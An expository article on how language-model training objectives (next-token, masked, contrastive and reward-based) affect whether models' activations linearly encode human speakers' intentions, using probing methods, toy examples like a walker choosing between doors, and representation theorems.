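# How the pretraining objective affects whether models explicitly represent human intentions

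## What does it mean for a model to represent an intention?

A language model learns from text, nearly all of it written by people who wanted something, such as an answer or a sale. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve one score, called the training objective. For most language models, this score measures how well the model predicts the next word, without any reference to what the writer wanted. A model may still come to encode the writer's aims if doing so helps it predict the next word. Researchers look for such encodings by training small classifiers on the network's internal activity. Other training objectives might make people's intentions easier or harder to find there. This matters to people who supervise AI systems and want to know what a system has inferred about the people it deals with.

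### What lies behind a question

Suppose a stranger asks a passer-by, "Is the bank open on Sunday?" The stranger is requesting information to help achieve a goal, perhaps to pay in a cheque before Monday. The question also rests on the beliefs that there is a bank nearby and that the passer-by may know its hours. These beliefs can be false (the branch may have closed last year), and a helpful reply would correct them. The stranger may also be hiding their purpose, as a burglar would while asking in exactly the same words.

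A speaker's words alone do not show what the speaker intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat. A promise the speaker does not intend to keep is still a promise, and it reads just like a sincere one.

*A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (Perrault and Allen, 1980) describes an early attempt to compute a speaker's goals, using a program that simulated a railway information clerk. A shop clerk who hears "Where are the steaks?" and replies "How many do you want?" has inferred that the customer wants steaks. "Do you know when the train leaves?" is usually a request for the time, but a parent leaving a child at the station may only want to confirm that the child knows. Perrault and Allen also repeat the philosopher Paul Grice's example of someone who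 throws a coin out of the window so that a greedy visitor will run after it. The thrower wants the visitor gone, but the trick works whether or not the visitor recognises that. Most speakers leave clues because they want their listeners to grasp the request, and often the goal as well, but someone with a concealed purpose has reason to remove those clues.

A model's replies can also be evidence of whether it represents an intention. *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (2023) compared human and machine answers to questions such as "Do you have iced tea?" The hypothesis was that people who have to say no will add information relevant to the asker's practical decision and leave out other menu items.

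The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. Research on models of text and behaviour mostly concerns the second, which is what a person is trying to achieve by saying or doing something.

### Four training objectives

Next-token training works through a passage from left to right. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The loss, which *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states in its standard form, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that did come next:

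$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here θ is the model's parameters and N is the length of the passage. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model assigns the right token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it assigns a probability of 0.01.

Masked training hides some tokens and has the model fill them in. *BERT* (2018) took the idea from the cloze test, the fill-in-the-gap exercise familiar from language classes. Its advantage is that the model can combine the context on the left of a gap with the context on the right. If M is the set of hidden positions and $x_{\setminus M}$ is the passage with those positions blanked out, the loss as *Entropy-aware Masking for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) defines it is

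$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} = -\sum_{i\in M}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{\setminus M})$$

This formula sums the loss over only the hidden positions, while the first averages it over the whole passage. The change to the right of the vertical bar matters more for the question about the bank, because a masked model's input includes the rest of the conversation, even the part where the stranger mentions the cheque.

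Contrastive training does not ask for any words. The model gets a context c, such as the question, and N candidate replies, of which one really followed and the others come from elsewhere. It has to pick out the real one. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced the usual loss, InfoNCE:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{f(x^{+},c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j,c)}\right]$$

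The function f gives a positive score for how well a reply fits a context, and $x^{+}$ is the true reply. At the optimum, f is proportional to p(x|c)/p(x), the factor by which the context c makes a reply x more likely than it is in general. A model can therefore ignore anything that all replies have in common. Minimising the loss also maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between context and reply, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

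Reward-based training drops the requirement to match recorded text. The model produces a whole sequence of actions τ (for a language model, the tokens of a reply) and receives a reward R(τ). *Foundations of Large Language Models* writes the objective as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives it for any reinforcement learner, an expected return to be maximised:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

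where $\pi_\theta$ is the model regarded as a policy for choosing actions. In general the return can discount later rewards by a factor γ. Developers who train language models on human ratings normally set γ to 1, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), because they optimise the completed reply and not its individual tokens.

None of the four formulas contains a term for anyone's goal. If a model learns to infer goals during training, it does so because inferring them lowers the loss or raises the reward.

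### Three strengths of representation

At each layer, a model turns every token into an activation vector h, a list of often several thousand numbers. Saying that h "represents" the stranger's goal can mean at least three things.

In the weakest sense, a model represents an intention if some decoder, however complicated, can recover the goal from the representation h. This condition is easy to meet. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses nothing of its input, an expressive enough decoder with enough data can learn any task from it. The decoder might therefore be doing all the inference itself.

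A goal is linearly readable if a linear probe can predict it on new data, well above suitable baselines. The probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) proposed it as a tool for studying what each layer of a network contributes. In Hewitt and Liang's notation it is

$$\hat{y} \sim \text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

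The matrix A and the vector b are learned from labelled examples while the model stays frozen. Softmax then turns the resulting scores into probabilities. With two labels, the classifier reduces to one direction in activation space and a threshold.

Finally, a model causally uses a goal if changing the goal's encoding changes the output as expected. For example, replacing the encoding of "wants to pay in a cheque" with that of "wants to meet a friend outside" should make the model stop giving advice about cash machines. Linear probes can't reliably test for causal use, because they can detect variables that don't affect the output and miss some that do.

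Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues for a similarly demanding notion of representation. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state is part of the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but on this account it does not represent the ink, because nobody's navigation depends on that information.

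### Recoverable but not linearly readable

Remarks about a dinner can show how the first two strengths differ. Here a = 1 if the wording is praise, and b = 1 if the tone is ironic. The variable of interest, y, is whether the speaker means to praise the cook.

| Remark | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical and sincere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Praising and sincere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Critical and ironic | 0 | 1 | 1 |
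| Praising and ironic | 1 | 1 | 0 |

So y is the exclusive-or (XOR) of a and b, which equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose the activation vector is h = (a, b). A linear probe computes w₁a + w₂b + c and predicts praise when the sum is positive. To get every row right, it needs c < 0, w₁ + c > 0, w₂ + c > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c < 0. Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, but adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0. No values of w₁, w₂ and c satisfy both, so the best any linear probe can do is get three of the four rows right.

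A decoder with one nonlinear unit, u = max(0, a + b − 1), does not have this problem, because a + b − 2u equals y in every row. If a later layer of the model computes u and stores it next to a and b, a linear probe on that layer can recover the speaker's intention perfectly. Since u is computed from a and b, it adds no information about the speaker, but it puts the existing information in a form that a linear probe can use.

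Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this idea exact. Intercepted messages in cipher contain, in the classical sense of information, almost everything about the enemy's plans, yet they are useless to a reader who cannot decrypt them. So Xu and colleagues define information relative to a family V of predictors that the observer is able to use:

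$$H_V(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in V}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right], \qquad I_V(X\to Y) = H_V(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_V(Y\mid X)$$

The first quantity is the lowest average loss a predictor in V can reach given X. The second is the improvement over the best prediction without X. If the four dinner remarks are equally common, y has one bit of uncertainty. When V contains every possible function, all of that bit is usable from h. When V contains only linear probes that output probabilities, the best one assigns 0.5 to every row, so the usable information is zero. The usable information rises to one bit once the model has added u, because computation can create usable information even though it can't create information in the classical sense.

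### Checks on a probe

A probe can score well for several reasons unrelated to intentions. For example, if 80 of 100 askers in a test set are sincere, a probe that always outputs "sincere" is right 80% of the time, so the score to beat is 80%.

The probe may also have memorised which label goes with each word. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks, in which they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 fixed tags and trained probes to predict it from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. On real parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% and a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3%. On the random tags, they scored 71.2% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between real and random scores selectivity, and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. They also probed a network whose upper layers were untrained. It scored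 96.3% on real tags, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second layer, though with much lower selectivity. A result about intentions needs a similar comparison with an untrained network.

Intentions need a different control from the one used for tags, because an intention does not belong to a word as a tag does. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addressed a similar problem with a variable that depended partly on a state's position in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls gave every state at a given position the same random label, and another shuffled the true labels among states at the same position. For intentions, one could similarly shuffle goals among utterances built from the same template.

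Control tasks are an imperfect test of a probe because success on random labels doesn't have to come from the probe alone. Each random tag is a function of the word, and the model's activations encode the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through a prompt to the model. The probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Selectivity is more useful for comparing similar probes than as an absolute measure.

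Testing a probe on situations held out of its training is probably the most important check for intentions. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) lists the usual versions of this test for probes of moral content: keeping every example with a given word (such as "betray") out of training, paraphrasing the test sentences, or building sentences in which a surface cue does not match the label. With whole sentence constructions held out, the paper's probe still scored 0.85, compared with 0.60 for a classifier that saw only which words occurred.

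The dinner table example shows why such tests matter. In a training set of sincere remarks, b is always 0, so a and y are identical. A probe trained on those remarks could learn either one, and the two give opposite answers when someone is ironic. *Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses this problem and credits it to Marks, who observed that real models often make XORs of features linearly readable. In the paper's toy network, reading the XOR took much larger weights than reading the plain feature, so a probe with the usual penalty on large weights would tend to learn the plain feature. That helps a researcher who wants the plain feature, but here it would produce a probe that detects the wording and misses the intention.

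A nonlinear probe trained on the same data shows whether the linear probe is missing something. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), the nonlinear probe raised accuracy from .804 to .852 in one network, but in some others it recovered nothing extra and usually did worse. Nonlinear probes memorise more readily, so any advantage they show must also hold up against the control task.

Only intervention can establish that a model uses the information a probe detects, and interventions sometimes find no evidence of such use. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a linear probe distinguished true premises from false ones with 0.77 accuracy, but its direction did not engage the mechanism that sustained the model's false statements. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found informative probes in two models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Intervening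 along a single direction had an effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon but an effect indistinguishable from zero in BAGEL, where removing a larger set of directions had no selective effect either. The paper interprets this to mean that the information in BAGEL is entangled with the model's general abilities.

Negative results can also be misleading. An intervention on one direction may have no effect because the model has a second copy of the variable elsewhere. A probe may find nothing because it had too little data, so *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) works out a threshold for when a null result is informative.

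### Criteria borrowed from belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for when a model's internal marking of sentences as true or false should be considered belief-like. The criteria concern what the model itself treats as true, not what a person in the text wants or believes, but they carry over fairly well to representations of human intentions. A model can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

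Accuracy requires the decoded values to be mostly right in cases where the model ought to get them right. Accuracy alone doesn't show that a model represents truth, because many other properties coincide with truth on any usable dataset. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested other researchers' truth probes, which were trained on sentences without negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%. This problem is worse for intentions, since the label is often an annotator's guess. A probe trained on such labels may learn what a typical reader would assume about the stranger outside the bank.

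Coherence requires that the reading stay the same when a question is rephrased, and that readings combine sensibly. For example, "Does the bank open on Sundays?" should yield the same goal as the original question. Uniformity requires that one decoding method work across subjects, so a probe trained on questions about banks should also work on questions about trains. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that the evidence on uniformity is mildly discouraging in the case of truth, since Marks and Tegmark found different truth directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities.

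Use is the hardest to test because the effect of editing a representation can be hard to predict. If an experimenter edits the word "People" from plural to singular inside a model, the next verb should change from "are" to "is". But changing a truth value could have almost any effect, depending on what else the model is doing. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest cases where the effect is predictable. For example, if an experimenter pushes the encoding of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, a model advising someone about to walk out into the rain should stop recommending the umbrella. Goals seem to fall somewhere between grammatical number and truth values in predictability, since the best reply to a changed goal is often fairly obvious.

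### What linear readability offers an overseer

An overseer, meaning a person or program that monitors a model at work, has practical reasons to prefer a linear readout. A two-way linear probe on activations of 4,096 numbers needs about 4,096 multiplications per token, while a model with 7 billion parameters needs billions, so the probe can run on every token as the model produces it. The probe also needs relatively few labelled examples. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating usable information shrinks as the sample grows and is smaller for simpler families of predictors. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) notes that linearly encoded features are easy for the model to use too, since a typical layer begins with a linear function and can pick up such a feature in one step.

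A linear probe misses features that the model encodes nonlinearly, as in XOR, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that evidence of linear encoding for one feature does not justify assuming it for another. A probe also doesn't show whether the model uses the feature it detects. Interventions could show this, but they take far more compute to run across a whole model. Concealed purposes are harder to probe for because the probe needs labels. Experimenters can write stories in which they know that the man asking about Sunday hours is a burglar, but records of real conversations seldom come with such labels. Before an overseer can rely on a probe trained on the stories, it has to work on real conversations too.

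## Why would a training objective reward inferring intentions?

Next-token training often rewards a model for inferring people's goals, as Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). People write to achieve something, and their goals affect the words they choose. A model that can infer a writer's goals from the first half of a document should therefore predict the second half better.

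### Text as evidence about its author

Andreas starts from a standard model of human action. A writer has beliefs B about the world and desires D about how it should be. From these the writer forms an intention I to communicate something, and the intention produces an utterance U:

$$(B,D)\sim p_{\text{agent}},\qquad I\sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot\mid B,D),\qquad U\sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot\mid I)$$

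The training data contain only utterances, not the beliefs, desires and intentions behind them. But most documents have a single author, so the early sentences are evidence about the same beliefs, desires and intentions that shape the later ones. Someone who has just written that rutabagas are sentient probably holds other unusual beliefs, and predicting the next sentence well requires allowing for them. Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and causally use them to generate text.

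To illustrate this, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. The first type believed one set of propositions, the second believed a different set, and the third believed everything in both, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no author labels. Halfway through a new article, a linear probe on the network's activations identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for the first type, it generated that type's propositions 89% of the time.

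The rest of the evidence came from earlier experiments on real text. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive. Setting the neuron's value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. Li and colleagues used linear probes to recover the states of objects in stories and laboratory protocols from a language model's representations, with up to 97% accuracy. After they edited the representation of a beaker to indicate that the beaker was empty, the model never generated an instruction to pour it out. Lin and colleagues raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith".

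Andreas describes these results as narrow slices, which seems right. The review neuron comes closest to representing an intention, since reviewers intend to express an attitude. The beaker result concerns facts about the world, and its models (BART and T5) learned by restoring corrupted text, so it isn't evidence about next-token training alone. The Professor Smith result shows a change in behaviour but not what caused it inside the model. In the encyclopedia, the author's type determined which propositions could appear, so training rewarded inferring it unusually strongly.

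The argument also applies to many things other than goals. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) uses a similar picture, in which each document has a hidden context that affects all of its words. That context could just as well be a topic or a style.

A more serious objection is that training on prediction rewards a model only for keeping information that changes its predictions. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, states formally that a model's loss does not increase if it drops any part of the past that does not affect the probabilities of the next token. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, found something similar in small transformers trained on sequences of numbers, where each sequence had its own unknown average and spread. After ten numbers, a linear probe could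 recover the tenth number and the statistics needed for prediction, but it could recover the first nine numbers only roughly. A model could likewise drop a writer's goal if the goal made too little difference to the words that followed.

### A walker and two doors

A small example shows how much difference a goal can make. A walker enters a corridor with a door at each end and is equally likely to want the left or the right one. Each step goes towards the chosen door with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2, and the walker always reaches the chosen door eventually.

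Suppose the first three steps are right, right, left. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the walker wants the right door is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8\times0.8\times0.2}{0.5\times0.8\times0.8\times0.2+0.5\times0.2\times0.2\times0.8}=\frac{0.064}{0.080}=0.8$$

The step left cancels one of the steps right, so the probabilities are the same as after a single step right. The next step is to the right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

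A model that ignored the first three steps would give each direction a probability of 0.5, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Inferring the goal reduces this to 0.904 bits for the next step, a gain of 0.096, and to 0.722 bits for the final door, a gain of 0.278. Training a model to predict the final door therefore rewards inferring the goal about three times as much as training it to predict the next step. The next step depends less on the goal because even a walker who wants the right door goes left a fifth of the time.

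Hong's analysis gives the same figure by calculating how much loss a model adds when it merges two histories. A model that treats right, right, left and its mirror image as the same history has to predict 0.5 after both. Hong shows that the added loss is the average divergence between the correct prediction and the merged one, which here is 0.096 bits.

The threefold difference applies to a single prediction, though, and a next-token model makes one at every step. Over a ten-step stretch of a long walk, keeping track of the likely door improves these predictions by a total of 1.85 bits on average. It improves a single prediction of the final door, made after those ten steps, by 0.93 bits. If the record ends by naming the door, a next-token model has to predict that name too. Next-token training can therefore strongly reward inferring a goal that affects a long stretch of text, but gives very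 little reward for inferring one that affects only a few words.

### Hidden steps, matched endings and open doors

A masked model may see how a walk ends. If it has to fill in the fourth step of a walk whose record ends with "right door", it can predict a step to the right with probability 0.8. Someone who knew the walker's goal could do no better, and the other steps add no information. In this case, masked training rewards copying the door from the end of the record to the gap. It gives the model no reason to infer the door from the walker's steps unless the ending is also hidden. BERT's training selected 15% of tokens for prediction, so the ending would usually be visible under that scheme. A probe that finds the door in such a model may only be detecting the copied information, and it could fail on a walk that is still under way.

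In *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) treat the causal and masked objectives as differing only in the context available for each prediction. They derived error bounds of the same order for both, and found that both performed comparably when learning simple functions from examples. But their examples are independent draws from a task, and no single example reveals the task the way an ending reveals the door.

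Contrastive training can give the model the beginning (right, right, left) and have it pick the true ending from several candidates. Suppose there are two candidates, one at each door. InfoNCE trains the model to compute p(x|c)/p(x), where x is the ending and c is the beginning. This ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the right door and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the left. The best model then gives the right door a probability of 1.6/2.0 = 0.8, and its uncertainty is 0.722 bits, the same as when it predicts the ending directly. Knowing the beginning reduces uncertainty less when the mismatches are chosen randomly, because half of them end at the same door as the true ending. The reduction averages 0.139 bits with two candidates and approaches 0.278 bits as the number of candidates grows.

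The model might also match the pairs by a shortcut. If the data are videos and every corridor has its own wall colour, it can match beginnings to endings by colour and ignore the door. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (Gulati and Nemenman, 2026) tested this kind of shortcut by adding visual noise to videos of a simulated moving dot and a real pendulum, then probing for the dot's position or the pendulum's angle. When the noise changed from frame to frame, the probes did about as well as a network trained directly on those values. When each video had its own fixed noise pattern, the error rose towards that of random guessing as the noise grew stronger. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) had earlier found the same failure with the dot.

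Gulati and Nemenman fixed the problem by taking the mismatched frames from the same video. All the candidates then shared the noise pattern, so it no longer helped to tell them apart. For goals, this fix could backfire. Like the wall colour, the walker's door stays the same throughout a walk, so among frames from a single walk, knowing the door helps only by indicating where the walker will be next. Endings from other walks in corridors of the same colour would be a better choice.

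Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) give a mathematical reason for caution in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that a model with the lowest possible loss discards any feature that all the candidates share with the original. They also prove that the loss can reach its minimum whether or not the model keeps a given feature. In experiments on images that varied in colour, shape and texture, models with lower loss tended to encode colour better and the other two worse.

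Reward-based training differs because the model has to act. For example, a partner might open doors for the walker, with a reward of 1 for the correct door and 0 for the wrong one. After the walker steps right, right, left, opening the right-hand door earns 0.8 on average. A partner that ignored the steps would earn 0.5, so inferring the goal adds 0.3 to the average reward. However, the partner only needs to know which door is more likely, so it gains nothing by distinguishing a probability of 0.8 from the 0.94 it would reach after two steps right and none left.

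If we add a button that opens both doors and earns 0.9, the distinction between probabilities of 0.8 and 0.94 becomes useful, because the partner should press the button at 0.8 and open only the right door at 0.94. If the button earned 1, the partner could press it every time, and training would give it no reason to represent the walker's goal, because knowing the goal would never change the best action.

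### How much the goal adds

In all these cases, the pressure to infer an intention depends on how much the intention says about the target, beyond what the visible context already says. To write this down, let Y be the target and let s be whatever the model can use without working out what the walker wants, such as a visible ending or a wall colour. Let q be the probabilities of the possible goals that it could infer from the rest of the context. The average gain from the inference is a conditional mutual information:

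$$I(q;Y\mid s)=H(Y\mid s)-H(Y\mid s,q)$$

Here H is the average remaining uncertainty. For reward-based training, the corresponding quantity is the increase in expected reward when the model can use q. The table gives the figures in bits for a single history (right, right, left).

| Task | Using s alone | Using s and q | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next step | 1 | 0.904 | 0.096 |
| Predict the final door | 1 | 0.722 | 0.278 |
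| Fill in a hidden step, with the ending visible | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0 |
| Choose between endings at different doors, with the same wall colour | 1 | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| Choose between endings with different wall colours | 0 | 0 | 0 |

How much a model gains from inferring intentions depends on the data as much as on the objective. If a letter opens with "I am writing to complain", its purpose is already explicit, so even next-token training rewards a model little for inferring it from the rest of the letter.

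Training also isn't guaranteed to find a large gain. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) studies a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point. The model gets a map, the start and the destination, and has to write out the path between them. Only the first step requires a choice, because every later point has just one way onward.

Transformers with ordinary next-token training learned to follow the paths but chose the first step at random, so with five paths they succeeded at most about a fifth of the time. The destination was visible, and using it would have removed all the uncertainty about that step, about 2.3 bits. But once a model can follow a path from its first point, only one prediction in each example depends on the destination. Hu and colleagues prove that learning to make that prediction is at least as hard as learning whether a string of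 bits has an odd or even sum, which is notoriously difficult with the usual training methods. Models solved the task when they were trained to predict something different.

### The predictive state

Goals help a predictor only through their effect on the future, so it is useful to ask what a perfect predictor would have to remember. A function of the past, $b_t = g(x_{1:t})$, is a predictive state if it gives the same probabilities for the whole future as the past itself does:

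$$P(X_{t+1:T}\mid b_t)=P(X_{t+1:T}\mid x_{1:t})$$

Hu and colleagues and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) give equivalent definitions under the name "belief state", although a belief state need not describe anyone's beliefs. The complete past is always a belief state. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) define a version that groups two pasts together exactly when every possible future has the same probability after one as after the other. They prove that remembering only the group allows predictions as accurate as remembering everything, and that no equally accurate summary needs less memory. For the walker, right-right-left, right-left-right and left-right-right belong to one group, because only the number of steps in each direction affects the future.

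The definition covers the whole future, whereas next-token training scores one token at a time. If the corridor has a narrow stretch where everyone must walk straight ahead, the walker's next step there is certain whatever their goal. Hu and colleagues use a simpler case with two equally common sequences, ACA and BCB. The second letter is always C, so a perfect next-token predictor can have identical final-layer activations for A and B in the first position. It can still predict the third letter correctly, because a transformer can look back at the first.

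But a model that permanently discards the goal will make worse predictions once the corridor widens again. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to explain why next-token training can lead a model to keep information about the distant future. In one of the paper's tiny transformers, the final layer had lost some of that information, but it was still linearly represented across all the layers combined.

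Even a complete predictive state need not contain the intention as a separate variable. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, describe systems whose state consists entirely of predictions about observable events. A model of the walker could store just the number 0.68, the probability p that the next step is to the right. The probability of two steps right in a row is then p − 0.16 = 0.52, and similar formulas give every other prediction. No part of this model stands for a door, but the probability that the walker is heading for the right-hand door is easy to calculate from p as (p − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.8.

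In other cases the goal can't be worked out at all. Suppose the walker wants either a bank or a café, the bank is behind the right-hand door in half of the buildings, and the record never shows which building it is. The steps depend only on the combination of goal and layout. A perfect predictor would still give the right-hand door a probability of 0.8, but the chance that the walker wants the bank would remain 0.5. The reasons behind a goal can't be worked out either, such as whether someone heading for the bank means to pay in a cheque or rob it, as long as both kinds of visitor walk alike.

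The records may not show that anyone had a goal. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden mechanisms can produce the same stream of data, and they expect a trained model to reflect the smallest one. For example, a ball on a bumpy, tilted floor could move towards the lower door with probability 0.8 at each bounce. If half of the floors tilted each way, the ball would leave exactly the same records as the walker, and a perfect predictor would need the same predictive state for both.

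## When is an inferred intention linearly readable?

A model that infers a customer's goal could store the result in many forms, and a linear probe can read only some of them. The form is more constrained in a language model's last layer than in the others, because the model computes token probabilities from weighted sums of the activations there. Several groups have used this constraint, or a similar one, to prove that training makes hidden variables linearly readable under certain conditions. The proofs are most convincing for intentions that show in the text, and they give little reason to expect that intentions people conceal will be linearly readable.

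### What the last layer must contain

To predict the next token, a language model compares its final activation vector f(x), computed from the context x, with a vector g(y) for every token y in its vocabulary:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y)\right)}{Z(x)}$$

This is the softmax, and Z(x) is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels out of any comparison between two tokens:

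$$\log\frac{p(y_1\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=f(x)^\top\left(g(y_1)-g(y_0)\right)$$

The log-odds between two possible next tokens are a weighted sum of the final activations. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum of activations, so it can always recover these log-odds.

This settles some cases. In the dinner-table example, the guest's intention was an XOR of wording and tone. Suppose the cook replies "Thanks" whenever a guest means to praise the food, and "Sorry" otherwise. A model that predicts these replies well gives "Thanks" a higher probability than "Sorry" after sincere praise or ironic criticism, and a lower one after ironic praise or sincere criticism. Its final activations therefore separate the remarks by intention along the direction g(Thanks) − g(Sorry), even if no linear probe could do so at an earlier layer.

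If an intention doesn't change the probability of any next token, it doesn't change any of the log-odds in the equation, so the last layer doesn't have to encode it. The activations could still encode it, but only along directions that have no effect on the output. Hong points out that a perfect next-token predictor's activations can vary along such directions.

Most of the theorems assume a diversity condition, which requires the differences between token vectors to span the whole activation space. The condition is fairly mild. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, note that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, while its activation vectors have at most thousands of entries. When diversity holds, the token probabilities completely determine the final activations, so an intention that doesn't affect the next token's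 probabilities leaves no trace in the last layer, although earlier layers may keep it for later use.

### From tokens to concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, connect the activations to the hidden variables behind the text. In their model, a set of discrete concepts c generates both the context and the next token:

$$p(x,y)=\sum_{c}p(x\mid c)\,p(y\mid c)\,p(c)$$

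The concepts can depend on one another in any way, but once they are known, the context must provide no further help in predicting the next token. So c has to include everything that connects the context to the next token. A speaker's intention is one of very many such concepts, along with topic, grammar and tone.

For any combination of concepts compatible with x and y, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\log p(c\mid x)+\log p(y\mid c)-\log p(c\mid x,y)$$

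The softmax gives another expression for the left-hand side, f(x)ᵀg(y) − log Z(x). Liu and colleagues set the two equal and average over c, weighting each combination by p(c|y). They then subtract the equation for a reference token y₀, which removes log Z(x). Repeating this for enough tokens produces a system of linear equations, and diversity guarantees that they can solve it for f(x):

$$f(x)=A\left[\log p(c\mid x)\right]+b-e(x)$$

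The square brackets contain the log-probability of each combination of concepts given the context. The vector b is constant, and e(x) is an error from the term log p(c|x,y). The matrix A depends on the differences p(c|y_j) − p(c|y₀), which measure how much more strongly token y_j indicates c than y₀ does.

If the error is negligible, the final activations are a linear mixture of the log-probabilities that an ideal reader would assign to the concepts. Log-probabilities are convenient for a probe because evidence combines by addition. A clue that is twice as likely under one goal as under another shifts their log-odds by log 2, however strong the earlier evidence was.

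Besides diversity, Liu and colleagues need three things to make the error small:

- Someone who has read the context and the next token must be almost certain of the concepts. The remaining doubt is ε = 1 − max p(c|x,y), and it has to approach zero.
- The total-variation condition compares what two tokens suggest about the concepts when seen without any context. The distance between p(c|y_i) and p(c|y₀), which is half the sum of the absolute differences, must shrink faster than 1/|log ε|.
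- The coverage condition makes a similar comparison with the context included. Swapping one token for the other may change the log-probability of any relevant combination by at most δ, which must also approach zero.

Before the equations are solved for f(x), these together bound each component of the error by roughly 2 × TV × |log ε| + δ, where TV is the total-variation distance.

This bound doesn't establish that the error is small compared with the signal. The matrix A comes from the same differences between tokens that the total-variation condition makes small, so the condition shrinks the signal along with the error. If the unlikely combinations have probabilities of around ε, the signal is also about TV × |log ε|.

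Suppose a customer writing to a shop wants either a refund or a replacement, and the two goals are equally common. The next word of the letter is either "refund" or "replacement", and it matches the customer's goal with probability r. Let q be the probability, given the letter so far, that the customer wants a refund.

| q | Log-odds of the goal | Log-odds of the word, r = 1 | Log-odds of the word, r = 0.8 |
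|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 6.91 | 1.38 |

When the word always matches the goal, the activations have to track the log-odds of the goal exactly. When it matches only 80% of the time, the log-odds of the word can never exceed 1.39. A linear probe can still identify which goal is more likely, but it can barely distinguish a probability of 0.95 from one of 0.999. The total-variation distance between the word's distributions under the two goals is 0.6, so the theorem's conditions don't hold, but the goal is still linearly readable in the ordinary sense because the activations move in the right direction.

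Liu and colleagues also state an exact version for ε = 0, which works in cases like r = 1. But if the next word leaves several concepts open and only the context rules some of them out, the averages in the proof include the logarithm of zero, which is undefined.

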